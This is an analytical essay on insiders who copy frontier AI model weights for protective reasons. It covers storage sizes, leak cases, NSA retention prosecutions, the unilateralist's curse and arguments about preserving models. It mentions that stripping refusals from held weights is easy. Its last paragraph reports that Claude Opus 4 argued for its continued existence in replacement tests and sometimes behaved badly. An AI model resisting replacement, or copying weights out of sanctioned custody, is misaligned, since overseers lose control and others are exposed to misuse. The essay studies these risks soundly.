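# Well-meaning insiders and unauthorised copies of frontier AI model weights

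## What a private copy of model weights is, and what is known to have happened

A frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, is stored as a set of files. The files hold the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access over the internet. Customers send requests and get answers, but the files stay on servers that the company controls. Some employees can access the files because they train, test or run the model. They are insiders, people whose jobs give them authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or knowledge.

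An insider with that access could keep a private copy, meaning one held outside the company's approved storage and without its permission. The obvious motive is money, but an insider might also copy the weights to guard against their loss, to save a model that the company plans to delete, or to preserve evidence of what a model can do. A well-meaning insider is someone who makes a private copy for such reasons, believing that this protects the organisation, the public or the model. Whether that belief matters depends partly on who could use the copy and what they could do with it.

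### The files and what a holder can do with them

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines weights as the parameters that represent the strength of connection between nodes in a neural network. Training changes the weights step by step, and developers save them at intervals as checkpoints. A company therefore holds many sets of weights for what the public knows as one model, including some from before the model was trained to refuse harmful requests. A private copy of one of those would have few safeguards from the start.

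The storage a model needs is the number of its parameters times the space each one takes. For a model of one trillion parameters at two bytes each, a common precision, that gives:

10^12 parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^12 bytes = 2 terabytes (TB)

Developers can also round each weight to four bits, which is half a byte:

10^12 parameters × 0.5 bytes = 0.5 × 10^12 bytes = 0.5 TB

The rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, and real files are slightly larger because they also store scaling factors. A checkpoint saved for resuming training can be several times larger than the weights alone because it includes the training algorithm's working state. One trillion parameters is a round number, used here because the leading companies seldom publish their parameter counts, but the order of magnitude is realistic. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, cites an estimate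 that puts the weights of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, in the terabytes.

Two terabytes fits on a portable drive, but it is still a lot of data to move. RAND counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender because it makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Rounding the weights to four bits cuts that size by three quarters. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out another advantage for the defender, which is that a company can gather its weights on secured servers as discrete files. It cannot do this with research know-how, which sits in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. They add that access to the weights can reveal some of that know-how.

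Anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. According to estimates in RAND's study, training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Both models are old now and prices have changed, but training is still the expensive part. The holder does need computing power, which for a model with a trillion parameters means a server with several specialised chips rather than a laptop. The holder also needs the architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but RAND thinks that someone might infer it from the weights.

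A company limits misuse of its model partly by monitoring what customers ask and partly by training the model to refuse some requests. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that someone with the weights can avoid the monitoring by running the model independently and can remove the refusals with further training. Removing refusals is routine on models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Those models were open, not stolen, but the technique requires little besides the weights.

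A well-meaning insider may do none of this. The drive may sit in a cupboard for years, and the model may never run. But anyone who obtains the drive gets all the same powers, whether that is a burglar, a flatmate or an intelligence service.

The holder can also pass the copy on. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so handing back one drive does not show that no other copies exist. Bengio and colleagues write that hosting sites can take down a model with published weights, which puts off many casual users, but people who have already downloaded it can keep it or host it elsewhere, and the developer cannot push a fix to copies outside its control. They expect stolen weights of closed models to pose similar risks, potentially without any of the mitigations. A company can still hope to recover a single copy held by a known person, but not one that has been posted publicly.

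### Which insiders, and which copies

US government definitions of insider risk do not require malice. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) collect these definitions in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* to argue that AI models can be insiders, but officials wrote them with people in mind. The National Insider Threat Task Force, a federal body, describes the threat that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect US networks, likewise includes harm done "intentionally or unintentionally". Pistillo and colleagues read such wording as covering an insider who believes the act is righteous or harmless. This is their interpretation, but a fair one, since a definition that covers people who do not know they are doing harm can hardly exclude people who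 act on purpose and think the act is good.

At an AI company, the definition covers a person who has authorised access and does something with it that can cause damage. Nobody will dispute that an engineer who copies weights has authorised access, but a well-meaning insider would dispute that the copy can cause damage, since it was meant to prevent damage. The disagreement is over whether exposing the weights to theft counts as damage even if nobody steals them.

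Very different kinds of insider can be responsible for the same file transfer. A malicious insider copies weights to sell them, help a rival or hurt the company. A careless insider breaks a rule without meaning to, for instance by leaving a checkpoint in a folder that too many colleagues can open. A well-meaning insider knowingly breaks a rule for the sake of something that seems more important. Better instructions and safer default settings can reduce carelessness, but they do much less to stop someone who understands the rule and has decided to break it.

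An authorised backup may match a private copy bit for bit, but the company has approved the backup, recorded it and made someone responsible for it. If the company later decides to delete the model, change its encryption keys or investigate a leak, it knows that the backup exists and can deal with it. None of this applies to a private copy, however carefully its owner looks after it. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights includes "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". An attacker can ignore a well-defended original if a weaker duplicate exists. Authorised backups carry some of this risk too, but the company can at least choose how to secure them.

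RAND interviewed 32 experts for its study, and those who commented generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Part of the reason is the number of people with access. Nevo imagined a company where 50 employees can read the full weights and the chief executive is 98% confident of each one's honesty. The chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98^50, or about 0.36, so there is a nearly two-thirds chance that at least one is not. The 98% is an assumption, and the calculation holds only if each employee's honesty is independent of the others'. That independence looks doubtful for protective motives, because news that a company will delete a model reaches everyone at about the same time, and the employees inclined to save it would all be tempted in the same week. One would then expect long periods with no copying and occasionally several copies at once.

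### The public record

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an employee at a frontier AI company keeping a private copy of weights for protective reasons. Bengio and colleagues also knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leak, and arguably a second, of a leading model of the day that its developer could no longer take back. This is compatible with the finding on theft because in both leaks the developer had already shared the weights outside the company, and they spread from there.

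The clearer case is LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered in 2023 to researchers who applied for access. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a downloadable copy on the message board 4chan, and it spread through online AI communities. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, so at two bytes each it took up 130 gigabytes, about a fifteenth of the size of the trillion-parameter model in the calculation above. Meta could decide which researchers to approve, but it could not control the files once they were on other people's machines.

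A model from Mistral, a French AI company, also leaked online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and attributed it to an employee of a customer with early access. No public evidence suggests that this employee, or whoever posted LLaMA, wanted to safeguard the model or worked for its developer. The two leaks are therefore poor precedents for protective copying, but they are better evidence of what can happen to copies. In both cases the weights leaked from a place the developer did not guard, and one person was enough to make the loss permanent. A copy on a drive in a well-meaning employee's flat is vulnerable in the same way.

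Most later cases concern material other than weights. The US Department of Justice announced the conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who uploaded more than two thousand pages of the company's AI trade secrets to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleged in a lawsuit that the researcher Xuechen Li took secrets about its Grok models to bring to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). OpenAI alleges that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (2026). Both allegations describe someone changing employers, and neither includes any sign that the person wanted to protect a model.

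People use the words "leak" and "theft" loosely for AI models, as two incidents at Anthropic in spring 2026 show. In March, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), a packaging error exposed 500,000 lines of source code from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The "theft" in that title refers to Anthropic's separate accusation that Chinese firms used networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities, a method that imitates a model without copying its weights. In April, a handful of people in a private Discord group reportedly gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had presented as too dangerous to release. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, calls this a leak, but the article reports access to the model, which a company can cut off, rather than possession of its files.

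There were two more cases at OpenAI in October 2026, neither of which is known to have involved copied weights. The company dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety group (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). One of its engineers was also charged over a hidden recording device, though the company said no weights were taken (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*).

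The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that protective copies do not exist. A leak becomes public because strangers get hold of the file. A protective copy succeeds when nothing happens, and its keeper has every reason to say nothing. A company that discovers one may well prefer a quiet dismissal to an announcement that its staff could take the weights. Reports of state attacks have a similar bias. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, so a count of detected operations would be too low. Spies are better at hiding their tracks than a worried engineer is, but an unused drive also leaves outsiders very little to find.

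An example with invented numbers shows how weak the public silence is as evidence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that at least one insider has made such a copy and that, if one has, there is a 10% chance the public would have heard of it. Having heard nothing, the observer should lower the first estimate only to about 47%. If the chance of the public hearing were 90%, the same silence would lower it to about 9%. Nobody knows the true rate of discovery, but the reasons for secrecy suggest it is closer to 10% than to 90%. The silence is evidence against the possibility that protective copying is common and often ends in a public leak, but it is no reason to assume that such copies exist.

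No case of protective copying has been confirmed, so arguments about it have to rely on principle and on what insiders have done in other fields. One view is that an unauthorised copy is a breach whatever the motive, because good intentions don't make the weights any less exposed. A second is that taking a copy can sometimes be right, or even a duty, if the alternative is an irreversible loss or the concealment of a danger. A third is that private copies are a result of poor recovery arrangements, since employees who trusted the company's authorised backups would not need their own.

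## The view that an unauthorised copy is a breach whatever the motive

Security staff judge a copy by who could get hold of it. An intelligence service that finds a model's weights on an engineer's home computer gets the same files whether the engineer meant to sell the model or preserve it. A company pays people to install updates, read access logs and respond to intrusions on its own servers. An engineer with a copy at home has to do all of this alone in their spare time, and the attackers may be professionals.

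If someone steals the weights from a drive in an employee's flat, the company may also not find out until the model appears online. It has some chance of noticing a theft from its own servers, and can then warn the government or its customers. RAND's advice to keep fewer copies follows from the same reasoning.

On this view, the breach is complete once the weights leave approved storage, and a person's reasons for keeping a copy matter only in deciding how to treat that person. Much of the case for this strict view comes from what happened to government secrets that people took home. Two cases from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, are especially well documented. Neither man said he was protecting the material, so these cases are evidence about custody rather than protective motives. Wen Ho Lee, a nuclear weapons scientist who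 said he was making backups, is a closer match for those motives.

### Nghia Pho and the tools on a home computer

Nghia Hoang Pho joined the NSA in April 2006 and wrote software for Tailored Access Operations, the agency's unit for breaking into foreign computer networks. According to the Justice Department's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Federal Prison*, he took home top-secret material, on paper and in digital form, from 2010 until March 2015 and kept it in several places in his Maryland house. The department called the quantity "massive" without giving a figure. Pho knew he had no permission to do this, and his training had covered the danger of storing such material outside approved places.

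According to the Associated Press (2018), Pho told the court that he wanted to work from home and earn a promotion. In a letter quoted in emptywheel's *The Two Legitimacy Problems with the Nghia Pho Sentence* (2018), he wrote that he needed extra time to prepare a good performance assessment because he hoped for a higher salary before he retired. Prosecutors replied that nobody needs five years of classified files for an annual review, and that some of the material had nothing to do with his work. According to FindLaw, Judge George Russell saw no proof of malicious intent but said, "We wouldn't be here if he'd just left the materials in the office."

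On 25 September 2018 Russell sentenced Pho to 66 months in prison, followed by three years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for eight years. Russell seemed troubled that David Petraeus, a former CIA director, had received only probation for keeping classified information at home and sharing it with his biographer. That concern seems to have mattered at least as much as Pho's motive, so the gap is not good evidence that Russell gave him credit for a harmless one.

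The offence itself did not depend on motive. According to the Justice Department's plea agreement (2017), prosecutors would have had to prove that Pho had unauthorised possession of documents, that the documents related to national defence, and that he wilfully kept them instead of handing them to someone entitled to receive them. A company's model weights would not ordinarily count as national defence information, so the case does not indicate how a court would treat an AI engineer. It does show a legal system treating retention as a serious wrong regardless of its purpose.

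Admiral Michael Rogers (2018), then director of the NSA, wrote to the judge that once the government loses control of classified material, it must often treat the material as compromised because it can no longer be certain that the material is secret. The agency had to account for everything Pho had exposed, and it abandoned some important initiatives. Rogers compared this to interrupting surgeons mid-operation to check whether an instrument is still sterile, which stops the operation even if the instrument is clean.

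Rogers was writing for the injured party shortly before a sentencing, and the public cannot check which initiatives the NSA gave up. But his reasoning is sound even without those details. An owner who cannot rule out theft must either pay for precautions or accept the risk, and the person with the copy has imposed a burden either way. An intelligence agency can retire an exposed hacking tool and build another, but an AI company would have fewer precautions available because stolen weights keep working whatever their developer does.

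It is less certain whether anyone stole Pho's files. In December 2017, Volz and Walcott of Reuters cited an unnamed US intelligence official who said that Russian hackers had taken them from his home computer. The official also said that Pho was the NSA employee whom the press had linked to antivirus software from Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow-based company. Some US officials have said that Russian intelligence used this software to reach his files. Kaspersky denies this, and the court papers unsealed at the time of his plea do not seem to mention Russian intelligence or Kaspersky.

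Kaspersky Lab's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* gives the company's version. It does not name Pho, but it describes a computer in the Baltimore area holding what looked like the source code of NSA hacking tools. In autumn 2014 the company's software flagged the tools as malware and sent an archive of them to its analysts, along with four documents with classification markings. Kaspersky says its chief executive had the archive deleted. It also says the user had installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office, apparently with the antivirus switched off, and that this copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for outsiders.

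The backdoor is convenient for Kaspersky because it means more people could have taken the files. Even so, the company admits that a routine malware scan sent classified files from the machine to its own analysts. If the computer was Pho's, as the unnamed official's account implies, the files got out without any spy having to target him, even though he wrote hacking software for a living.

An anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection of NSA hacking tools, and criminals used them in ransomware attacks that crippled hospitals and shipping firms. Many people presumed that Pho's computer was one of the sources, though emptywheel had heard that he could not have been the only one. CyberScoop's *Former NSA employee sentenced to 66 months for taking home classified info* carries a correction stating that it was unknown whether his case had any connection with the leak.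 The argument from custody does not depend on that connection, and anyone who uses the attacks to support it is relying on harm that nobody has traced to him.

### Harold Martin's two decades of hoarding

Harold Martin took far more and kept it far longer. From 1993 to 2016 he worked for at least seven private companies as a contractor at various government agencies. According to the Justice Department's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*, he admitted stealing classified material from the late 1990s until August 2016, when he was arrested.

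Investigators seized six full boxes of paper and dozens of computers and storage devices. The Justice Department (2016) told the court that the devices held "conservatively" 50 terabytes of data, which is the size of 25 copies of a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. That figure covers everything on the devices, so Martin may have stolen less than 50 terabytes of secrets. In the same filing, as quoted by Techdirt, the department said that officials still had to determine the source and classification of the data.

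He stored the material less securely than Pho did. Many marked documents lay openly in his home office or in the back seat and boot of his car, which he routinely parked in his driveway, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Contractor Over 20 Years Stole More Than 50 Terabytes*. Anyone who broke into the car could have taken top-secret papers. He kept other material in a shed, according to The Columbian's *Government alleges huge theft by NSA contractor*.

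Martin's lawyers portrayed him as an eccentric hoarder, but prosecutors at first hinted at a worse motive. According to the filing quoted by eWeek, one printed document had handwritten notes on the back that explained basic concepts, as if for readers outside the intelligence agencies. Prosecutors also alleged that he had talked online with people in Russian and other languages. But Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019) reported that officials never found proof that he shared anything. People wondered whether Martin, too, had supplied the Shadow Brokers, and emptywheel raised the question in the headline of *Has Hal Martin Finally Gotten the Government to Admit He Didn't Feed* (2018). He eventually pleaded guilty to a single count of wilful retention, the same offence Pho had admitted.

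In July 2019 Judge Richard Bennett gave him nine years in prison, the term his plea agreement with the Justice Department (2019) called for. He received a much longer sentence than the man whose files had reportedly gone to Russia, even though there was no proof that the material he took had reached anyone else. The government told the court that it often has to treat material taken this way as compromised, and change or abandon programmes as a result, even when it cannot show that anyone else saw it.

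The two men were bad custodians, which weakens any inference from them to every private copy. An encrypted drive that never touches the internet is a much harder target than a home computer running pirated software or a box on the back seat of a car. But a company cannot inspect copies it does not know about, so it cannot tell the careful keepers from the careless ones. Even Pho told prosecutors that he had handled the information "with care".

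### How the most mistaken judgement comes to decide

Besides the argument about storage, security staff have a separate one about judgement, which applies even if the engineer stores the copy securely. Many people could have copied the model, and the one who did is not a random member of that group.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take some action alone. Each person estimates the action's value with some error. If the action is harmful, most of the group will probably recognise this and not take it. But it will still happen if one person overestimates its value badly enough, and a larger group is more likely to contain such a person. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response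 to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winning bidder may have paid too much, at least in the other bidders' estimation.

One example is the release of rabbits in Australia. Many settlers could have released rabbits into the wild, and in 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly remarking that a few could do little harm. They spread across the country and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin seems to have meant well, but nobody could undo the release.

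The mathematics is short. Suppose that an action has a true value V, which is negative, and that each person sees V plus a random error. Let p be the chance that one person's error is large enough to make the action look good. With N people whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and colleagues assume that people's estimates of an action's value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, the chance p that one person wrongly goes ahead is about 16%. The chance that at least one person does so rises to 58% with five people who can each act, and to 97% with 20. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action, because the person who most overestimates the action's value decides whether it happens.

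Consider a company where 200 people have access to a model's weights, and suppose that each has a 1% chance of deciding to make a private copy. Both numbers are illustrative. The chance of at least one copy is:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

So even if an idea is bad enough that 99 out of 100 employees would reject it, someone at the company will probably still make a private copy. If each employee's chance of making one is 0.1% rather than 1%, the chance that at least one of them does falls to 18%.

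The smaller figure may well be nearer the truth in normal times. Volz and Walcott counted Pho as at least the third NSA employee or contractor in two years to face charges of improperly taking classified information, and the agency employs tens of thousands of people. That is a tiny rate, though charges undercount the problem, since one man kept taking material for five years and another for nearly twenty. The normal rate is also a poor guide to a week in which an AI company announces that it will delete a model and many employees are tempted to copy the weights at the same time.

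### What several copies add up to

A similar sum applies to the copies themselves. Suppose that five employees each keep one, and that each copy has an independent 3% chance per year of falling into someone else's hands. Over five years that makes 25 copy-years, and the chance of at least one compromise is:

1 − 0.97^25 ≈ 0.53

Again the inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often strangers get into the homes and computers of AI engineers. At 0.3% per year, the result is 7%. The result also depends on the risks being independent. If all five keepers used the same online storage service, one break-in might expose every copy. In the extreme case where the copies are always compromised together, the chance over five years drops to 14%, the same as for a single copy.

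Combining the two calculations gives the chance that at least one copy gets out. If 200 people each have a 1% chance of copying the weights, and each copy then faces a 3% yearly risk of getting out for five years, that chance is about 25%. It falls to about 3% if either input is ten times smaller, and to 0.3% if both are. The result varies so much that a security team could choose inputs to alarm executives, or an engineer could choose them to justify keeping a copy.

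| Chance that each person copies | Yearly risk to each copy | Chance that at least one copy gets out in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 3% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The numbers are therefore not enough to decide whether a private copy is worth the risk. They are more useful for explaining why the risk looks smaller to the engineer who makes the copy than to the company. The engineer is thinking about one drive with one careful owner, while the company has to consider everyone who might reason the same way.

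Private copies also differ from the actions in the model of Bostrom and colleagues because they accumulate, whereas the model treats an action as done once anyone has done it. Suppose each copy has a 90% chance of still being readable when somebody needs it. One copy then gives 90% protection against loss, two give 99%, and a third adds less than one percentage point. The yearly risk of compromise, at 3% per copy, rises from 3% to 5.9% to 8.7%. After the second copy, another adds little protection but almost as much risk as the one before. Because the copies are secret, the third engineer does not know about the first two.

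### Executives make mistakes too

A well-meaning insider can fairly reply that if one person's judgement is too unreliable to justify copying a model, it is also too unreliable to justify deleting one, and that at some companies a single executive may decide whether to delete a model.

The answer is correct but incomplete. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a deliberately silly rule under which only the tallest person in the group may act. The rule removes the bias towards action, because the most optimistic person no longer decides, but it does not protect against the tallest person's own errors. A chief executive who decides alone is in the same position, perhaps with better information, but also with commercial interests that may bias the decision.

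In their model, the decision procedure strongly affects how often a harmful action happens. In the earlier example of five people and an action with a true value of −1, the action happens 58% of the time if any of them can act alone, 16% if one designated person decides, and about 3% if the five hold a majority vote and respect it. The vote does best because a majority would have to make the same mistake, although this advantage shrinks if all five rely on the same bad information.

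The same reasoning applies to blocking. Suppose that an authorised backup would be worthwhile, with a true value of +1, and that five departments can each veto it. The chance that at least one does so is again 58%. A company could easily create this problem by asking the security, legal, privacy and finance teams to sign off separately on every request to preserve a model. The unilateralist's curse therefore supports a joint decision that everyone respects, including those who lose the vote. It does not support forbidding private copies and then leaving preservation to one executive, or to whichever department is most nervous.

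In the model, people also judge independently, whereas insiders at one company can talk to each other. Bostrom and colleagues accept this, and their first remedy is for people to share their information and reasoning before anyone acts. They add that talking is sometimes impractical and does not always produce agreement. Private copies face a more awkward obstacle, because an engineer who asks colleagues openly will probably have to give up the plan. The engineer may consult only sympathetic friends, who are likely to share the same mistakes.

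Someone who can't consult anyone can still correct for the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how good an action should look before a person goes ahead, given how many others could also take it. In their example, where values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the threshold rises from zero for a person alone to 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. An engineer who is one of 200 should therefore want a much stronger case than one that merely seems convincing, and should consider why the other 199 have apparently not copied the files.

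History poses a harder problem for this argument. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government study of the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case and admit that following their principle might not have made history go better. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this admission and argues that people who acted alone have usually done more good than harm. The original paper offers some replies. People may remember the successes better than the failures, and past societies may have been so deferential that a little extra unilateralism helped. An imagined vote could also include outsiders, many of whom might have backed Ellsberg.

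The appeal to outsiders is the weakest of these, because any insider can imagine a public that agrees. But Ellsberg differs from the keeper of a private copy in a way that does not depend on imagined public approval. He meant to give up control of the papers so that they would spread, whereas someone who keeps a model's weights at home to save the model must stop them from spreading for as long as the drive exists.

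## The view that taking a copy can sometimes be right

Many people admire Daniel Ellsberg even though he broke secrecy rules, and an engineer who copied model weights might hope for the same defence. No such engineer is known, so the case for copying has to draw on insiders who took other kinds of secrets, and on what philosophers and AI companies have written about preserving models.

An insider might want to break a monopoly on a dangerous technology, inform the public, or save a model from deletion. Breaking a monopoly means giving the weights to somebody else. Informing the public may require only part of the evidence, and perhaps not the weights. An insider has a reason to keep a complete copy and show it to nobody only if the aim is to save the model.

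### Theodore Hall and the fear of a monopoly

Theodore Hall was 18 when he joined the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. In late 1944, at 19, he met Soviet officials in New York and gave them a bundle of documents from the Los Alamos laboratory, according to The Independent's *Obituary*. He passed on more over the next months, including valuable information about the plutonium bomb. US codebreakers later found his name in a Soviet telegram, but the authorities never charged him because they did not want Moscow to know they could read its messages.

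Hall kept quiet for half a century. In 1997, according to the Associated Press article *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*, he gave two written statements for a book about him. He admitted no specific act of espionage but gave a motive: "I was worried about the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons". He thought another depression might follow the war and, according to The Independent, feared it could bring a fascist government to power in the United States.

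Hall also said he had planned to do much less than he did. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Theodore Hall; Gave Secrets to Soviets* (1999), he wrote that he had in mind "a brief encounter with a Soviet agent", only to let the Soviets know that the project existed. "With any luck" it might have stayed that way, he wrote, "but it was not to be." According to the book, he passed on a description of implosion, a way to set off a bomb by pressure, and then gave further details twice in 1945.

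ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024) presents the journalist David Lindorff's view that Hall may have saved the world. Lindorff credits Hall and Klaus Fuchs, another Los Alamos physicist who spied for Moscow, with ending the American nuclear monopoly and bringing about mutually assured destruction, in which neither side can attack without risking its own ruin.

It is hard to show that Hall prevented a nuclear attack. Gusterson (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports the belief that information from Hall and Fuchs brought the first Soviet test forward by about two years. (The *Bulletin* originally printed five and corrected it.) The test took place in 1949, so without the spies it might have happened in 1951. Hall prevented an attack only if the United States would otherwise have launched one in roughly those two years, and nobody can know whether it would have. Hall's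 share of any credit is smaller still because Fuchs, unknown to Hall, was independently passing on similar information.

A Russian weapons designer told Gusterson that he felt he could sleep again after the 1949 test. Gusterson can see why that would have pleased Hall, but thinks a world resting on nuclear deterrence is "nothing to celebrate".

Hall himself conceded an important part of the case against him. In a statement that The Independent reproduces, he called his younger self "immature, inexperienced and far too sure of myself" and said he had been mistaken about the nature of the Soviet state, though he still thought that the "brash youth had the right end of the stick". That mistake matters because someone who breaks a monopoly has to choose who gets the secret. Other physicists with the same worry responded differently. According to The Nation, Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt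 to share information with the Soviets, and Joseph Rotblat left the project. Their actions did not end the monopoly, but they also did not give Stalin a bomb design.

An AI employee might similarly fear that one company or government will dominate everyone with a model that nobody can match. Keeping a copy on a drive at home would not prevent this. The employee would have to give the weights to a rival, a foreign state or the public. The recipient could use them much sooner than the Soviets could use Hall's papers, because running the model takes only suitable servers, while Soviet engineers still had to make plutonium and build a bomb.

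Nuclear deterrence is also a poor guide, because a nuclear power hesitates to attack when it expects retaliation from a known enemy, but a criminal group that misuses a model may stay anonymous. Several companies now sell frontier models, so an employee who wants to break a monopoly would first have to show that one exists.

### Ellsberg's two sets of papers

Ellsberg has a better claim to have exhausted the alternatives. By his own account in *Pentagon Papers*, Senator William Fulbright had nearly all of his material by late December 1970, but Fulbright's aide had made it clear there would be no public hearings of the kind they had discussed. POV's *In Context* adds that Ellsberg also gave copies to two other antiwar members of Congress, George McGovern and Pete McCloskey, and that none of the three disclosed the contents. In March 1971 Ellsberg turned to Neil Sheehan, a reporter at *The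 New York Times*, which began publishing the material in June.

Even then, Ellsberg did not fully control what happened to his copy. Sheehan lied to him to get the papers, according to The Intercept (2023). This mattered less to Ellsberg, who wanted the papers to spread, than it would to someone hiding a model.

Copying the Pentagon Papers exposed them to a surprising number of people. In NPR's *Remembering Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers* (2023), Ellsberg describes spending months copying 7,000 pages, one at a time, in an advertising office that belonged to a friend of a friend. The police came twice because the owner had set off the burglar alarm. During one visit, Ellsberg's 13-year-old son was helping him copy while his 10-year-old daughter cut the words "top secret" off the pages.

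Ellsberg expected to spend the rest of his life in prison. He stood trial under the Espionage Act. In 1973 the judge dismissed the charges because officials in the Nixon administration had tapped his phone and broken into his psychiatrist's office, so no jury decided whether his reasons excused him.

He had also copied a second set of papers from his work at RAND, on American plans for nuclear war. This set was probably longer than the first, and he thought it mattered more than the Vietnam study. Among other things, he had learned that the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected an American first strike to kill 600 million people. But bombs were falling on Vietnam, so he decided to publish the Vietnam papers first and hold the nuclear ones back until after his trial.

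Ellsberg gave the secret documents to his brother, who hid them in a compost heap. When the FBI began probing the heap, his brother moved them to a rubbish dump and buried them under an iron stove to mark the place. In the summer of 1971, Tropical Storm Doria scattered the dump down the hillside. His brother searched for about two years, once with a mechanical digger, but didn't find the documents. Ellsberg told NPR that he regretted the loss for 40 years.

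This box is much closer to a private copy of weights than the published papers are, because Ellsberg was keeping it hidden for later. It failed as a backup, since he could not use it when he was ready. It was also a security failure, because nobody knew for certain where the documents had gone. A second box elsewhere would have protected him against the storm, but it would also have increased the risk of the FBI finding one.

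Much of the information eventually came out anyway. According to Undark, Ellsberg's 2017 book on the subject drew on his memory, his notes, and material the government had since released, partly in response to his own requests. This counts against the idea that the copy was the public's only chance to learn about the plans. But the public had to wait more than four decades, and if the plans were as dangerous as he believed, that was a long time to leave them unexamined.

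### Saving a model from deletion

Someone who wants to save a model may be fond of it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the model, released in March 2024, as "beloved by many users" inside and outside the company. Staff may also want to study old models, since a researcher who has found something odd in a model's behaviour cannot check it again once the weights are gone.

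The most ambitious reason is that the model might have moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively recommend that developers permanently store enough information about the most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later. Ideally, developers would save the full state of every running copy when it stops. If that costs too much, they should keep whatever they need to recreate that state exactly, including the trained model, the training data, the random seeds and what users typed. Failing that, they should keep enough for a close replica. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of the budget for running the systems on this storage.

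Part of their reasoning is that a company might have to restrict or shut down an early AI system because it could be dangerous, even though this may be unfair to the system. If the company keeps a copy, people could still compensate the system later, when they know how to do so safely.

That is a good argument for an authorised archive, but a much weaker one for an engineer keeping a copy on a private drive. Bostrom and Shulman also write that with digital minds, software piracy can be "tantamount to kidnapping and human trafficking". Someone with a private copy could run, alter or duplicate the model with nobody checking how it is treated. An engineer who wants to rescue a model out of concern for its moral status therefore has to take this objection seriously.

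It is also unclear whether stored weights would save anyone. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on Anthropic's policy, compares them to DNA. If scientists kept your DNA and later used it to create a happy person with your genes, you would not have survived. The essay acknowledges that weights, unlike DNA, encode a model's psychology, but argues that a perfect double of you in a distant galaxy would not let you survive either.

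Whether taking a copy preserves the morally important being depends on what that being is. If it is the model running on particular machines, or a single conversation, a file on a drive probably does not preserve it. If it can continue through anything that inherits its psychology by copying, the file might help. But an authorised backup would then help in the same way, so the private copy would matter only if the company kept no copy of its own.

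Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement, according to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). Opus 3 said it was "at peace with my own retirement" but hoped that its "spark" would endure. Anthropic warns that the context of an interview can bias such answers. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and sometimes behaved badly when it had no ethical way to avoid being replaced.

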